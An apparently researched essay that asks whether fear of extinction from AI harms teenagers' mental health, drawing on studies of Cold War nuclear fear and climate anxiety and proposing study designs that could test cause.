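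Worry about careers is common among computing students but does not seem overwhelming. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students rated their agreement that AI made them anxious about their prospects at 4.54 out of 7 on average, a little above the midpoint. Their agreement that AI had led them to learn new skills, or motivated them to, was lower, averaging 3.61.

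A student who dropped out of college because she expected AI to kill everyone would be a more striking case. To judge whether the fear had impaired her, someone would have to know how she slept, worked and got on with people before and after she came to believe this. News stories rarely include that information.

### How many such teenagers to expect by chance

Some teenagers will be both depressed and afraid of extinction from AI by coincidence. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 national survey in which 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had had a major depressive episode in the past year. Suppose that 5% of this age group feared extinction from AI, a figure assumed for illustration because nobody has measured it. If fear and depression were unrelated, 18% of that 5%, or 0.9% of the age group, would be both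 fearful and depressed.

| Out of 10,000 teenagers | Depressed in the past year | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear extinction from AI | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Do not fear it | 1,710 | 7,790 | 9,500 |

The United States has about 26 million people aged 12 to 17, so 0.9% would be more than 230,000 teenagers who are both depressed and afraid of extinction. McBain and colleagues also report that 60% of adolescents with a depressive episode receive some mental health care. If depressed teenagers who fear extinction receive care at the same rate, around 140,000 of them see a professional, so clinicians could often hear about fear of AI even if that fear had never made anyone depressed.

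If the fear does cause harm, and raises the rate of depression among the fearful from 18% to 27%, the number in the top left of the table goes up from 90 to 135. Someone who only meets teenagers who are both depressed and frightened can't tell whether there are 90 or 135 of them in every 10,000, because they tell the same story in both cases. Anecdotes about them therefore can't show whether the fear causes depression. To detect a difference, researchers have to compare the rate of depression among the 500 who are afraid with the rate among the 9,500 who aren't, which means also asking teenagers who are afraid but not depressed.

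### A study that could show cause

The comparison in the table would only establish a link between fear of AI and poor mental health. A longitudinal study could better test whether the fear causes the harm if it began before most of the teenagers were afraid and compared those who became frightened with classmates whose mood had been the same at the start. Researchers studying fear of nuclear war once followed young people for five years.

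A German research team already has most of what such a study needs. In *Current global crises and youth mental health in Germany*, Kaman, Devine and colleagues (2026) report on a group of young people they surveyed eight times between spring 2020 and autumn 2025, using established questionnaires on depression and anxiety. They list AI among the challenges facing young people, but they ask participants only whether they use it and what for. They do not ask how worried participants are about AI, as they do for the pandemic, war, the economy, climate change, terrorism, migration and social division.

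Adding a question about AI ending humanity, and a separate one about AI and jobs, would take very little effort. The last survey took place about a year before Coxon's post, so the team knows which participants were depressed before the September 2026 warnings, but it can't find out how afraid of AI they were at the time.

If 5% of teenagers are afraid of AI, a study would need roughly 3,500 teenagers in total to have a good chance of detecting a rise in depression from 18% to 27% among those who are afraid. Only 2,291 young people aged 11 to 21 have answered the German team's questions themselves across all eight surveys, and the average participant takes part in about half of the surveys. Researchers in several countries would probably have to ask the same questions and combine their results.

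Even a large study of this kind would leave some common causes unmeasured, but a randomized experiment could address this problem. It would be wrong to frighten teenagers for research, but some schools may want to teach about AI risk anyway. Researchers could randomly assign these schools to teach the lesson either this term or next year, and measure pupils' mood, sleep and fear of extinction in both groups beforehand, a few weeks later and again after six months. If pupils who had the lesson slept worse than those still waiting for it, differences in temperament or scrolling habits would be unlikely to explain the result. The finding would apply to lessons led by a teacher, which may upset teenagers less than viral posts do.

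## Did fear of nuclear war harm the children of the Cold War?

Between the early 1960s and the end of the Cold War, researchers asked more than 100,000 young people about nuclear war. Fear of nuclear war is the closest precedent for fear of extinction from AI, because people had built the weapons that might kill everyone, experts disagreed about the danger, and children learned of it from adults. The surveys leave little doubt that many children were afraid. There is much less evidence that the fear made them ill, and the one study that followed frightened teenagers for years could not establish whether fear was the cause of illness.

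### The early questionnaires

The psychologists Milton Schwebel and Sibylle Escalona each surveyed children after the Berlin crisis of 1961. According to The Harvard Crimson (1984), both found that children feared nuclear war and that many expected it.

In pilot studies described in *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964), Escalona and her colleagues asked 311 New York children aged 10 to 17 what the world might be like in about ten years and how they would like it to be different. The researchers avoided mentioning war in their questions, but 70% of the children brought up war or peace, and one answered, "We be dead."

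Escalona was convinced that doubt about humanity's future had a "corrosive and malignant influence" on children's development. She argued that children learn how to be adults by copying the adults around them, and these adults plainly had no answer to the bomb. She also argued that teenagers need something to grow up for, which they lose if they expect no future. The argument would apply just as well to AI. But Escalona had only collected children's written answers to four versions of a trial questionnaire, some of them within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, and had not measured anyone's development. She warned against drawing general conclusions, even about New York. She also thought the question was secondary if the danger was real, and compared studying children's feelings about it to reassuring the children in a burning house instead of putting out the fire.

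Research picked up again in the late 1970s, when the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force that published its report in 1982. For the task force, the psychiatrists John Mack and William Beardslee gave questionnaires to 1,143 high school students in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore between 1978 and 1980. They asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, and "What effects has the threat of nuclear war had on you?" The second question assumes there has been an effect. Beardslee acknowledged in a later review, *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986), that every question was about nuclear matters, so the students knew what the investigators were interested in. He called the results preliminary and pointed out that they didn't show how nuclear war compared with a teenager's other worries.

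Later accounts repeated the numbers without those cautions. Mack and Beardslee had found that about 40% of the students became aware of the nuclear threat by the age of 12. The Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Over Nuclear Age Education* (1985) gave what is apparently the same figure as the share who had "contemplated nuclear war" by that age.

### How nuclear war ranked among other worries

Other researchers included nuclear war in a list of ordinary worries without drawing attention to it, or let young people name their own worries. These are their results, as reported in Beardslee's review.

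| Who answered | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 913 Californians aged 11 to 19 | Rate 20 worries | Nuclear war third, after a parent's death and bad grades |
| 917 Swedes aged 13 to 15 | Rate a similar list | Nuclear war first |
| Over 1,000 Toronto students in grades 9 to 13 | Write down their three greatest worries | 51% mentioned war and peace, the most common answer |
| 6,851 Finns aged 12 to 18 | Write down their three main fears | 81% mentioned war |
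| 356 Chicago students in their second-last year of school | Name problems facing the world | About 20% mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy |

The Finnish survey, by Tytti Solantaus and colleagues, was mostly about health habits, and 81% of those who received it replied. It also had eight questions about war, and because it came by post, some teenagers may have read those before listing their fears. The Chicago result suggests that the numbers could be much lower in some places. Still, many teenagers thought of war without a prompt, whereas only about 3% of Pew's teenagers in 2025 mentioned the misuse of AI or AI as a threat.

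The best evidence on trends comes from Jerald Bachman of the University of Michigan, whose team surveyed between 16,000 and 19,000 final-year students at about 130 American high schools every spring. The share of boys who said they often worried about the chance of nuclear war rose from 7.2% in 1976 to 31.2% in 1982. In 1982, more than a third of both boys and girls agreed or mostly agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be "the fate of all mankind" within their lifetimes. But most students that year also agreed or mostly agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

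A third of a school year group believed in extinction, and if that belief were enough to make teenagers ill, we would expect all of them to have become ill. Beardslee wrote in 1986 that no study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious psychological illness, but he added that nobody had tested this in a serious large-scale study.

### Worriers who were doing well

In the Californian survey, which John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor ran in May 1983, the most worried students unexpectedly scored better than the others on self-esteem and adjustment. They talked to their parents about nuclear war more often and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. Goldenring and Doctor found the same in a second group of 250 students.

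Something similar turned up elsewhere. In Toronto, the more fearful students thought more about their own futures and were likelier to believe they could influence politics. The students who said they had no fear at all expressed the most helplessness. Finnish teenagers who felt able to help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no chance of change. And when Eric Chivian and Soviet doctors surveyed 293 children at two Soviet summer camps in 1983, almost 90% found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing, but 75% were positive about preventing it, against 25% of American children. (The Soviet children had nearly all taken part in official peace education and may have known which answer adults wanted.)

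These studies were all cross-sectional, so they can't show that worrying about the bomb did anyone any good. A confident girl from a talkative family may read the newspaper, worry about what is in it, and be well adjusted for reasons unrelated to war. The results do show that worry and helplessness are different, and that a teenager can feel a lot of one and little of the other.

Other cross-sectional studies found that fearful adolescents were more distressed. Recent research on adults has found a similar link. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, adults in Germany who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have probable depression (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022, *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*). *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports the same link among Czech university students. In the German survey, fear of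 conventional war was linked to depression at least as strongly as fear of nuclear war, so the prospect of extinction probably doesn't explain the link.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the surveys asked. A student who rates nuclear war as very worrying may be giving an opinion about world affairs rather than describing how she feels day to day. About 8% of the Toronto students reported fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day, and a small group of the Finns said that the threat affected their daily functioning. If the fear harmed anyone, it most likely harmed these people.

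### Were only some families afraid?

Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist, thought his colleagues had mistaken the fears of one social class for the fears of children in general. The Harvard Crimson reports that he interviewed some 100 children 25 to 30 times each and another 200 about five times. He found real fear of the bomb among some of the better-off children. Black children he knew in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked about drugs, drink and "a future of no work". According to Beardslee, Coles believed that the deeply concerned children mostly had upper-class parents who were active in the nuclear movement. Beardslee objected that Coles had not explained how he chose the children or which interviews he reported.

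Escalona's figures from twenty years earlier seem to fit Coles's account, but Bachman's much larger surveys show the reverse. In Escalona's study, war or peace came up in the answers of every upper-middle-class child and 39% of the poorest children (leaving out an unusually pessimistic group from Harlem). In Bachman's surveys, students who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46% of Black students expected annihilation in their lifetimes, compared with 34% of white students. In Toronto, students with daily fear also tended to come from poorer families.

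The two sets of results are compatible, because the researchers measured different things. Escalona recorded what came to mind first, which could be war but also jobs, gangs or having enough to eat. Bachman asked students directly if they agreed that nuclear war was likely. Poorer children seem to have expected nuclear war at least as much as richer ones, but they had more urgent things to think about, which was also Escalona's explanation. So Coles was probably right that the bomb mattered less in some children's lives, but wrong if he meant that only activists' children believed in the danger.

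### The Finnish study that followed teenagers for five years

*Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) was apparently the first study of nuclear fear to follow the same teenagers over time. Between 4 December 1990 and 16 January 1991, the day before the Gulf War began, 1,518 students at ten Finnish high schools filled in a questionnaire in class. One question was how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks, with six possible answers from "not at all" to "daily".

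About half of the respondents, 709 students, agreed to be contacted again, and 92% of those eligible answered in 1995. The team left out 23 people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier, and two with incomplete answers. That left 626, aged 15 to 19 at the start. In 1995 they completed the General Health Questionnaire, which covers recent strain, low mood, lost sleep and inability to cope. A score of 5 or more out of 36 counted as a probable common mental disorder.

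| Feared nuclear war in 1990–91 | Students | Scored 5 or more in 1995 | Odds ratio after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a high score in two groups. Among the students who had been afraid at least weekly, 59 scored high and 82 did not, so their odds were 0.72. Among those who had never been afraid, 63 scored high and 199 did not, so their odds were 0.32. The ratio of the two is 2.27. Adjusting for the controls reduced it to 2.01 (the abstract gives 2.05), with a 95% confidence interval from 1.26 to 3.21. The risk of a high score was less than double, since 42% of the first group scored high, about 1.7 times the 24% in the second. For the students who had been afraid less than once a week, the increase could have been due to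 chance.

The final calculation kept two controls, trait anxiety (a person's general tendency to be anxious) and an "immature defence style" (habits such as denying problems or blaming other people). The team also tested sex, social class, life events, self-esteem, social support, physical symptoms and a tendency to low mood. The link between fear and later disorder held with all of these in the model, which is much better evidence than anyone has on concern about AI.

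Even so, the students did not complete the General Health Questionnaire in 1990, so some of the frightened ones may already have been unwell. Leaving out those who had used mental health services would remove only those who had seen a professional. Poikolainen and colleagues also do not report on other fears. Students who feared cancer or a parent's death might have had the same odds five years later, in which case fear of nuclear war was only a sign of general anxiety.

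The timing raises another doubt, because the link was still there in 1995, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia and the United States were cutting their arsenals. A winter of fear at 16 could have had a lasting effect, but a vulnerability that made the same people fearful at 16 and strained at 21 explains the pattern more easily. The title of Poikolainen and colleagues' paper makes a causal claim, but in their conclusion they leave both explanations open and call frequent fear an indicator of risk.

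If the whole of the remaining link were causal, about 20 of the 141 frequently frightened students, or roughly 3% of all 626, would have stayed below the cut-off without their fear. This is a generous estimate of the harm, though it would fit LeCun's "small proportion" of students. A high score is also not a diagnosis, and 31% of the whole sample scored that high.

### The fight over nuclear lessons

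American teachers were by then arguing over whether schools should discuss nuclear war. In *Mounting Concern Over Nuclear War Begins To Involve Nation's Schools*, DeAbreu (1982) described a Chicago class working out where to put the morgue after a nuclear strike. At a private school in Massachusetts, students held hands in silence and imagined that the person opposite would die in a nuclear war. A new organisation, Educators for Social Responsibility, began promoting nuclear education that May. In 1983 the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, published a course for junior high schools called *Choices*.

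Children soon took part in the debate about nuclear weapons. *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears* (Mirga, 1983) reported that three children testified to a House committee over the strong objection of its Republican members. An 11-year-old from Iowa said, "I want a future, too."

In 1985 the psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn attacked both the research and the lessons in "Terrorizing Children", an article in the conservative magazine Commentary. A later Commentary article, *The Scandal of Peace Education*, credits them with showing that most of the surveys were done by amateurs and that even the rest were shoddy and political. It also argues that adults pass fear on to children very easily, so a lesson meant to relieve children's fear may create it. This argument applies directly to AI. Teachers using *Choices* showed pupils a mushroom cloud, read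 them a child's account of Hiroshima and had them map a one-megaton explosion onto their own city. The guide also told teachers that it was important "to admit your fears about nuclear war".

Some classroom material was plainly frightening. In *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner, quotes letters from 10- to 12-year-olds whose teachers had assigned *Warday*, a novel about nuclear war. "I pray I am lucky and die," one of them wrote. Schlafly picked the letters to make her case, and they don't show how the other pupils reacted to the book or how the child who wrote that line felt a month later. But it is hard to see what a ten-year-old gains from such an assignment.

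The educators replied that children were already afraid. Tony Wagner, president of Educators for Social Responsibility, told the Los Angeles Times that "the last thing anyone wants to do is instill fear where there is none." He had once asked a fourth-grader why schools should teach about nuclear matters. The boy hesitated, then answered, "So that when we all get blown away, we'll know why." Wagner did not want grammar schools to teach about weapons, but he thought their teachers should be ready to answer questions. He thought children wanted the facts from about the seventh or eighth grade, when they are 12 to 14. Beardslee argued that most young people heard about the bomb from the media and seldom discussed it with their parents. In California, 51% had never done so. He thought a partial account on the news could frighten them, while a fuller one from an adult they knew would at least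 mean they didn't have to deal with it alone.

Both sides distorted the surveys to support their case. Wagner said only 7% of teenage boys had worried about nuclear war in 1974, compared with half of high school students a decade later. The 7% appears to be Bachman's figure for 1976, which counted only boys who worried *often*; about 80% worried at least sometimes. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* used Bachman's results to support the opposite case, that campaigners were giving children nightmares and depression, but the figures it quotes measure worry.

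The dates make it unlikely that lessons caused most of the fear. Bachman recorded the rise to 31% by the spring of 1982. Educators for Social Responsibility started at the end of May, and Commentary itself says the campaigners' courses arrived that autumn. A few teachers had begun earlier, as DeAbreu's report shows, but hardly enough to change the results of a national survey. News coverage, the wider campaign for a nuclear freeze and the arms race itself are all possible causes.

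Adults argued for years about whether nuclear lessons helped or harmed children, but they had little evidence, and few researchers measured pupils before and after the lessons. Beardslee knew of one preliminary study with an encouraging result and called for a systematic evaluation of the courses.

### When over 80 million people watched the end of the world

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. Many people expected the film to turn the public against the arms race. Educators for Social Responsibility worried that it might do children more harm than good. Steyaert (1985) predicted that viewers would become less willing to act against nuclear war, because the film frightened them without giving them a clear way to remove the threat.

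*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports random national telephone surveys conducted on the night *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after it aired. It puts the audience at over 80 million, and its subtitle calls the results "unexpected". The film did not cause the great shift in opinion that had been expected, and it had little effect on support for a nuclear freeze. The belief that nuclear war was near did not surge either. Powell found that this belief had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared.

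Opinion about weapons policy is a poor measure of distress, however. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, asking how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. The results contradicted the impression given by opinion polls. Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin (1986), in their paper *The Day After*, drew on Schofield and Pavelchak's earlier findings to argue that the film had a marked emotional impact and that children of different ages should report different levels of nuclear fear.

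A viewer could therefore be shaken by the film and hold the same views on missiles the next morning. None of these studies followed children long enough to detect lasting harm, but they weaken the assumption that a huge audience means a huge effect. The same caution applies when people cite the 150 million views of Jacob Coxon's post.

### How AI differs from the bomb

In 1983 nobody doubted that nuclear weapons could kill people on a vast scale. They had already destroyed two cities, and experts argued about how likely a war was and who would survive it. With AI, experts also disagree about whether extinction is possible at all. A teenager who wants to disbelieve the warning can find a Turing Award winner who agrees with her, while a teenager in 1983 could find no comparable expert who denied what nuclear weapons could do. Some of the people warning about AI are also building it, which may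 make their warnings more convincing to her, or more disturbing, than a protester's.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is also something teenagers use, for homework and for advice on friendships. Everyday use may make AI seem too ordinary to be deadly, or it may remind anxious teenagers of extinction whenever they open their laptops. Researchers who studied nuclear fear never had to separate it from the fear that the same technology would take teenagers' future jobs.

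Fewer young people seem to expect disaster from AI than expected it from the bomb. In 1982, over a third of American final-year students thought annihilation was probable in their lifetimes, while 8% of the teenagers Pew surveyed in 2025 thought AI's impact on society would be very negative. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, and Pew asked a year before the September 2026 warnings. But if fear of AI harms those who feel it about as much as fear of the bomb did, it would have harmed fewer teenagers so far.

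That could change, because the nuclear threat, unlike the threat from AI, could be reduced by agreement between the two governments with the largest arsenals. They eventually did agree, so a 16-year-old who was frightened in 1983 saw the danger recede before she was 25. Today's 16-year-old hears that AI is becoming more capable every few months, and Coxon's warning came with a date, the end of the decade. Her fear could fade quickly if 2030 passes uneventfully, but until then each new model may give her another reason to think about the danger.

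## What does research on climate anxiety show about worry, distress and hope?

Researchers have surveyed far more young people about climate change than about AI, and have followed some of them for years. Most of the young people they survey are worried about the climate. Those who worry more tend to be more depressed, but studies that follow people over time suggest that climate concern causes little of that depression on average. A smaller group of adolescents who stay very worried for years have more symptoms, but nobody has yet shown whether the climate is the reason.

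### The surveys behind the headlines

The best-known figures come from *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in May and June 2021, 1,000 in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and just over 45% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. Three quarters said climate change made them think the future was frightening, and 56% said it made them think humanity was doomed.

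The 45% may include young people whom climate worry affected only mildly. The answer options were yes, no and "prefer not to say", so a student who slept badly once after watching a film about floods could count the same as one who had stopped going to lectures. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how severe the effects were, and that without measures of mental health they can't say whether climate anxiety damages it. The 45% is also an average across countries, with results ranging from 26% in the United States to 74% in India and the Philippines.

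They also concede that yes-or-no questions can exaggerate people's tendency to agree, and one of their results looks like a sign of this. People who felt more reassured by their governments reported more disruption to their daily lives, with a correlation of 0.21, almost the same as that between worry and disruption (0.22). If government inaction contributes to the distress, as they argue, reassured people should have reported less disruption. In the Philippines, 90% said that climate change made them afraid, but 48% also said it made them indifferent and 46% optimistic. Some people may have agreed with most of what they read. National differences could also explain the link between reassurance and disruption, because Indians and Filipinos reported the most of both.

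Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues (2024), in *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, put similar questions to 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25 between July and November 2023. They found that 58% were very or extremely worried, and 38% said their feelings affected their daily lives at least moderately. The second figure was higher than the 26% of Americans who had said yes in 2021, even though the new survey used a five-point scale, which should have reduced the problem with yes-or-no answers. Lewandowski and colleagues warn against reading this as a rise, because the sampling and the scales had changed. Every screen of their survey also showed details of a helpline in case the questions upset anyone, which may have led some respondents to think distress was a normal answer.

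Both teams recruited from online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, so neither sample was random. But people agreed to take part before they knew the topic, so their views on climate change didn't affect whether they agreed. When Lewandowski and colleagues revealed the topic, only 5% dropped out. The campaign group Avaaz or its foundation paid for both surveys but had no part in analysing the results.

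Neither survey is mainly about teenagers. The average age in the ten-country survey was almost 21, and only a fifth of the American sample was 16 or 17. A much larger school survey in Norway, with a response rate of 75%, had a less dramatic result. *Association between worries about climate change and mental health in Norwegian adolescents* (Dahhlen Granrud, Bonsaksen and Lien, 2022) reports that about 37% of the 139,841 adolescents who answered were worried about climate change. In *Associations between Mental Health, Lifestyle Factors and Worries about Climate Change*, which covers Norwegians aged 13 to 19, symptoms of depression were more common among those who were worried. However, fewer of the worried adolescents spent over an hour a day on social media, so heavy social media use is unlikely to explain both their worry and their low mood.

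The figures also depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they ask. In *Canadian adolescents' perceptions of how climate change is impacting their mental health*, 36% of adolescents thought that climate change was affecting their mental health. The same paper cites a survey of people aged 16 to 25 in which almost 78% said that their feelings about climate change were affecting their mental health.

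### Eight years with Australian adolescents

Sciberras and Fernando (2022), in *Climate change-related worry among Australian adolescents*, used data from a national study that had followed the same children since they were four or five. The children rated their worry about the environment and climate change on a four-point scale at ages 10–11, 12–13, 16–17 and 18–19. At 18–19 they also completed a questionnaire on depressive symptoms and said how much they followed the news and took part in politics. Sciberras and Fernando then used a statistical method to sort 2,244 adolescents into six groups with similar patterns of worry over the years.

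| Worry from age 10 to 19 | Share | Depressive symptoms at 18–19, compared with the moderate group | Interest in news and politics, compared with the moderate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 13% | Higher | Higher |
| Increasing | 24% | Not higher | Higher |
| Moderate throughout | 25% | | |
| Slightly decreasing | 13% | Higher | No difference reported |
| Steeply decreasing | 8% | Not higher | Lower for news only |
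| Low throughout | 17% | Not higher | Lower |

The increasing group is the most relevant to the claim that learning about a danger makes teenagers depressed. These 546 adolescents grew more worried as they got older, but they ended up with no more depressive symptoms than those whose worry had stayed moderate. In a podcast for the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health, Fernando said that some Australian politicians had argued against calling climate change urgent because doing so would frighten children and damage their mental health. He said his data did not show such a simple relationship.

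The 290 adolescents who were very worried at every age had more symptoms of depression. Sciberras and Fernando suspect that many of them worry about everything, including the climate. This is plausible, but the published analysis includes depression only at 18–19, so it can't show whether these adolescents were already unhappy at ten.

The adolescents whose worry decreased slightly also had more depressive symptoms than the moderate group, which is harder to explain. If worry about the climate simply caused depression, the group whose worry increased should have been worse off than this one. Perhaps some of these adolescents had become too depressed to care about the climate. Others may have been avoiding thinking about it, which Sciberras thinks is possible for adolescents who report little or declining worry.

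### What happens to worried people later

Most other researchers have measured climate anxiety and mental health at the same time. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* (Rana, Morris and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of studies of young adults, mostly university students. Climate anxiety and related fears about the environment had an average correlation of 0.29 with depression, 0.34 with general anxiety and 0.30 with stress. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the research on depression. When Rana and colleagues corrected for this, the correlation fell to 0.18, which would mean that climate anxiety accounts for about 3% of the variation in depressive symptoms.

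The uncorrected figures are very close to those for AI anxiety in Germany, although the questionnaires cover different subjects. One possible reason is that people who are prone to worry score higher on any questionnaire about worry. Some climate anxiety scales also include questions about sleeplessness and helplessness, which are symptoms of depression too, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same symptoms twice.

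Some evidence suggests that anxiety comes before worry about the climate. *Association of youth climate worry with current and past mental health symptoms* (Vergunst, Prentice and colleagues, 2023) compared how worried 1,325 Canadians were about the climate at 23 with their mental health at 15 and 17. Those who had been more anxious as teenagers were more worried about the climate as adults, according to a summary in *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress* (Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio, 2026).

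The most careful test of whether concern about climate change affects later mental health is *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025). It used data from a study of people born in and around Bristol, England, in the early 1990s. Participants said how concerned they were about climate change when they were about 30, then answered questionnaires on wellbeing, depression and anxiety over roughly the next two years. The researchers accounted for participants' earlier mental health, personality, income, parents' mental health and other factors. They published their analysis plan before they had access to the later mental health data, so they couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They found little evidence that concern about climate change caused worse mental health or lower wellbeing.

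Major-Smith and colleagues analysed data from 5,146 people, but only about 420 of them had complete data on every measure. They stress that their result applies to concern and may not hold for more severe anxiety. So many participants (41%) were "very concerned" that most of them were probably living normally. The participants were also twice the age of many teenagers who are now hearing about AI.

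Helminen and colleagues studied 34,318 people of all ages in the United Kingdom who answered questions about climate change and their mental health twice, about six years apart. Beliefs about climate change explained less than 0.1% of the variation in each later symptom of distress, while symptoms of distress explained between 0.1% and 0.5% of the variation in later beliefs. People who agreed that it was "too late to do anything" about climate change later felt slightly *less* under strain, which is the opposite of what would follow from LeCun's argument about despair. The effect is tiny, though, and may only mean that people who have given up on a problem stop thinking about it.

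Other researchers have found that worry does predict later distress. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites a New Zealand study in which people who were more concerned about climate change became somewhat more distressed over the following year, and data from 11 European countries in which climate worry was associated with a higher risk of anxiety. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* (Gordon, Bower and colleagues, 2026), 323 Australians aged about 20 rated their climate distress from 0 to 36. Each extra point was associated with 0.11 more points on a depression scale from 0 to 42. Someone with the highest possible climate distress would therefore score about four points higher on depression than an otherwise similar person with none. The team found no effect on anxiety, sleep or drinking.

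Gordon and colleagues recruited partly through social media, and about half of their participants already had at least moderate symptoms of depression. They collected their data in 2020 and 2021, after catastrophic bushfires and during the pandemic. Their result is compatible with Major-Smith and colleagues' if climate distress does slightly more harm to people who are already struggling, but their study is too small to establish this.

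### Acting, avoiding and finding meaning

Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, thinks researchers pay too much attention to whether worry itself is good or bad. In *Climate change worry among adolescents* (2021), a commentary on the Australian study, she recommends studying what young people do with their worry. *Eco-anxiety in children* describes the three ways of coping that she found in her research.

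- **Problem-focused coping** means trying to do something about climate change, such as looking for information, planning or taking action.
- **Emotion-focused coping** means trying to get rid of the bad feeling. Young people may tell themselves that the threat is exaggerated, avoid the news or distract themselves, but they may also talk to friends.
- **Meaning-focused coping** means accepting that the problem is real and finding reasons not to despair. A student might remind herself that societies have overcome terrible problems before, or that many capable people are working on this one.

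Ojala first studied 348 Swedes in three age groups, with average ages of about 12, 16 and 23. *Positive Youth Development in the Context of Climate Change* reports that all three groups drew hope mainly from meaning-focused coping, and that the children were the most likely to distance themselves from the problem. Ojala then surveyed 321 adolescents with an average age of 17. Those who used problem-focused or meaning-focused coping did more for the environment and were more confident that their actions would help, while those who played down the threat did less.

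Wellbeing followed a different pattern. Adolescents who relied on meaning-focused coping were more satisfied with their lives and had fewer negative feelings, but those who concentrated on solving the problem had more negative feelings, apparently because they also worried more. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope* suggests that taking action can backfire partly because it can make young people feel personally responsible for something they can't fix alone, which may lead to guilt or burnout. Acting with others may work better, according to *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*.

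*Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* summarises a similar distinction that Ojala makes between two kinds of hope. Constructive hope is confidence that people can limit climate change if they act together, and young people who have it do more for the environment. Hope based on denial comes from believing that the problem isn't serious, and young people who have it do less. Two people who say they are hopeful can therefore mean opposite things. Constructive hope is also compatible with worry, and two of the studies that *Eco-anxiety in children* reviews found that more worried young people were more hopeful. Some Cold War surveys found the same about nuclear war.

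Ojala's surveys can't establish whether frightened teenagers would benefit if adults taught them to act and find meaning. The surveys were cross-sectional, and a cheerful teenager may find it easier to see meaning in a bad situation. Researchers have not tested her model widely outside Sweden, and later results are less encouraging. Gordon and colleagues found no clear link between climate distress and problem-focused, emotion-focused or avoidant coping once they took other differences into account. In Major-Smith and colleagues' study, neither taking climate action nor believing that it worked changed the relationship between concern and mental health. Helminen and colleagues had expected people who felt politically powerless to suffer most, but people who thought that citizens could influence political decisions seemed to be the most vulnerable.

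None of these three teams measured meaning-focused coping, so it remains the most promising part of Ojala's model. Researchers would have to teach it to randomly chosen teenagers to find out whether it protects anyone.

### Illness or good sense?

Caroline Hickman, a psychotherapist and lead author of the ten-country survey, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that eco-anxiety is "a sign of mental health", in an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2021). She argues that the danger is real, so it would be stranger not to be afraid. Barratt (2021), in *Young people around the world report high levels of climate anxiety*, describes climate anxiety as "practical anxiety", a fear that moves people to respond to a threat, but adds that it can still have serious consequences for mental health.

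Most researchers agree with Hickman that climate anxiety is not a disorder, but they disagree more about when it needs treatment. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* considers it clinically significant when the emotions become hard to control, however real the danger is. Hickman and colleagues worry that viewing it as an individual problem lets governments avoid responsibility. A therapist who persuaded a teenager to stop caring about climate change would make her feel better but leave her less well informed.

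A fear can be fitting and still need treatment. A widow's grief is a fitting response to her husband's death, but her doctor should still help if she stops eating. Hickman and colleagues call climate distress a healthy response, but they also write that subjecting young people to climate anxiety can be regarded as cruel or even torturous. If the distress is that painful, teenagers should get help with it even if it is healthy.

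Sciberras and Fernando may be right that many of the persistently worried adolescents worry about everything. If so, a counsellor who assures one of them that her fear of climate change is rational could also miss an illness, because he may never discover that she is just as afraid of exams, burglars and her mother's health. She may need treatment for general anxiety, which she could get without being told that climate change is harmless.

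It is unclear how often counsellors face this choice. For *‘There’s no helpline’*, researchers talked to people involved in youth mental health services, who thought a certain amount of climate worry was healthy. One of them, who also worked as a counsellor, said the subject was not coming up in sessions with young people.

### Would fear of AI work the same way?

Young people can see climate change happening. In the American survey, 93% said at least one type of severe weather had affected their area in the past year, most often extreme heat. Those who reported more types were more distressed, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. Teenagers who fear extinction from AI have no similar experience of it and have to rely on what other people tell them, so the way adults talk about the danger may matter more for AI than for the climate.

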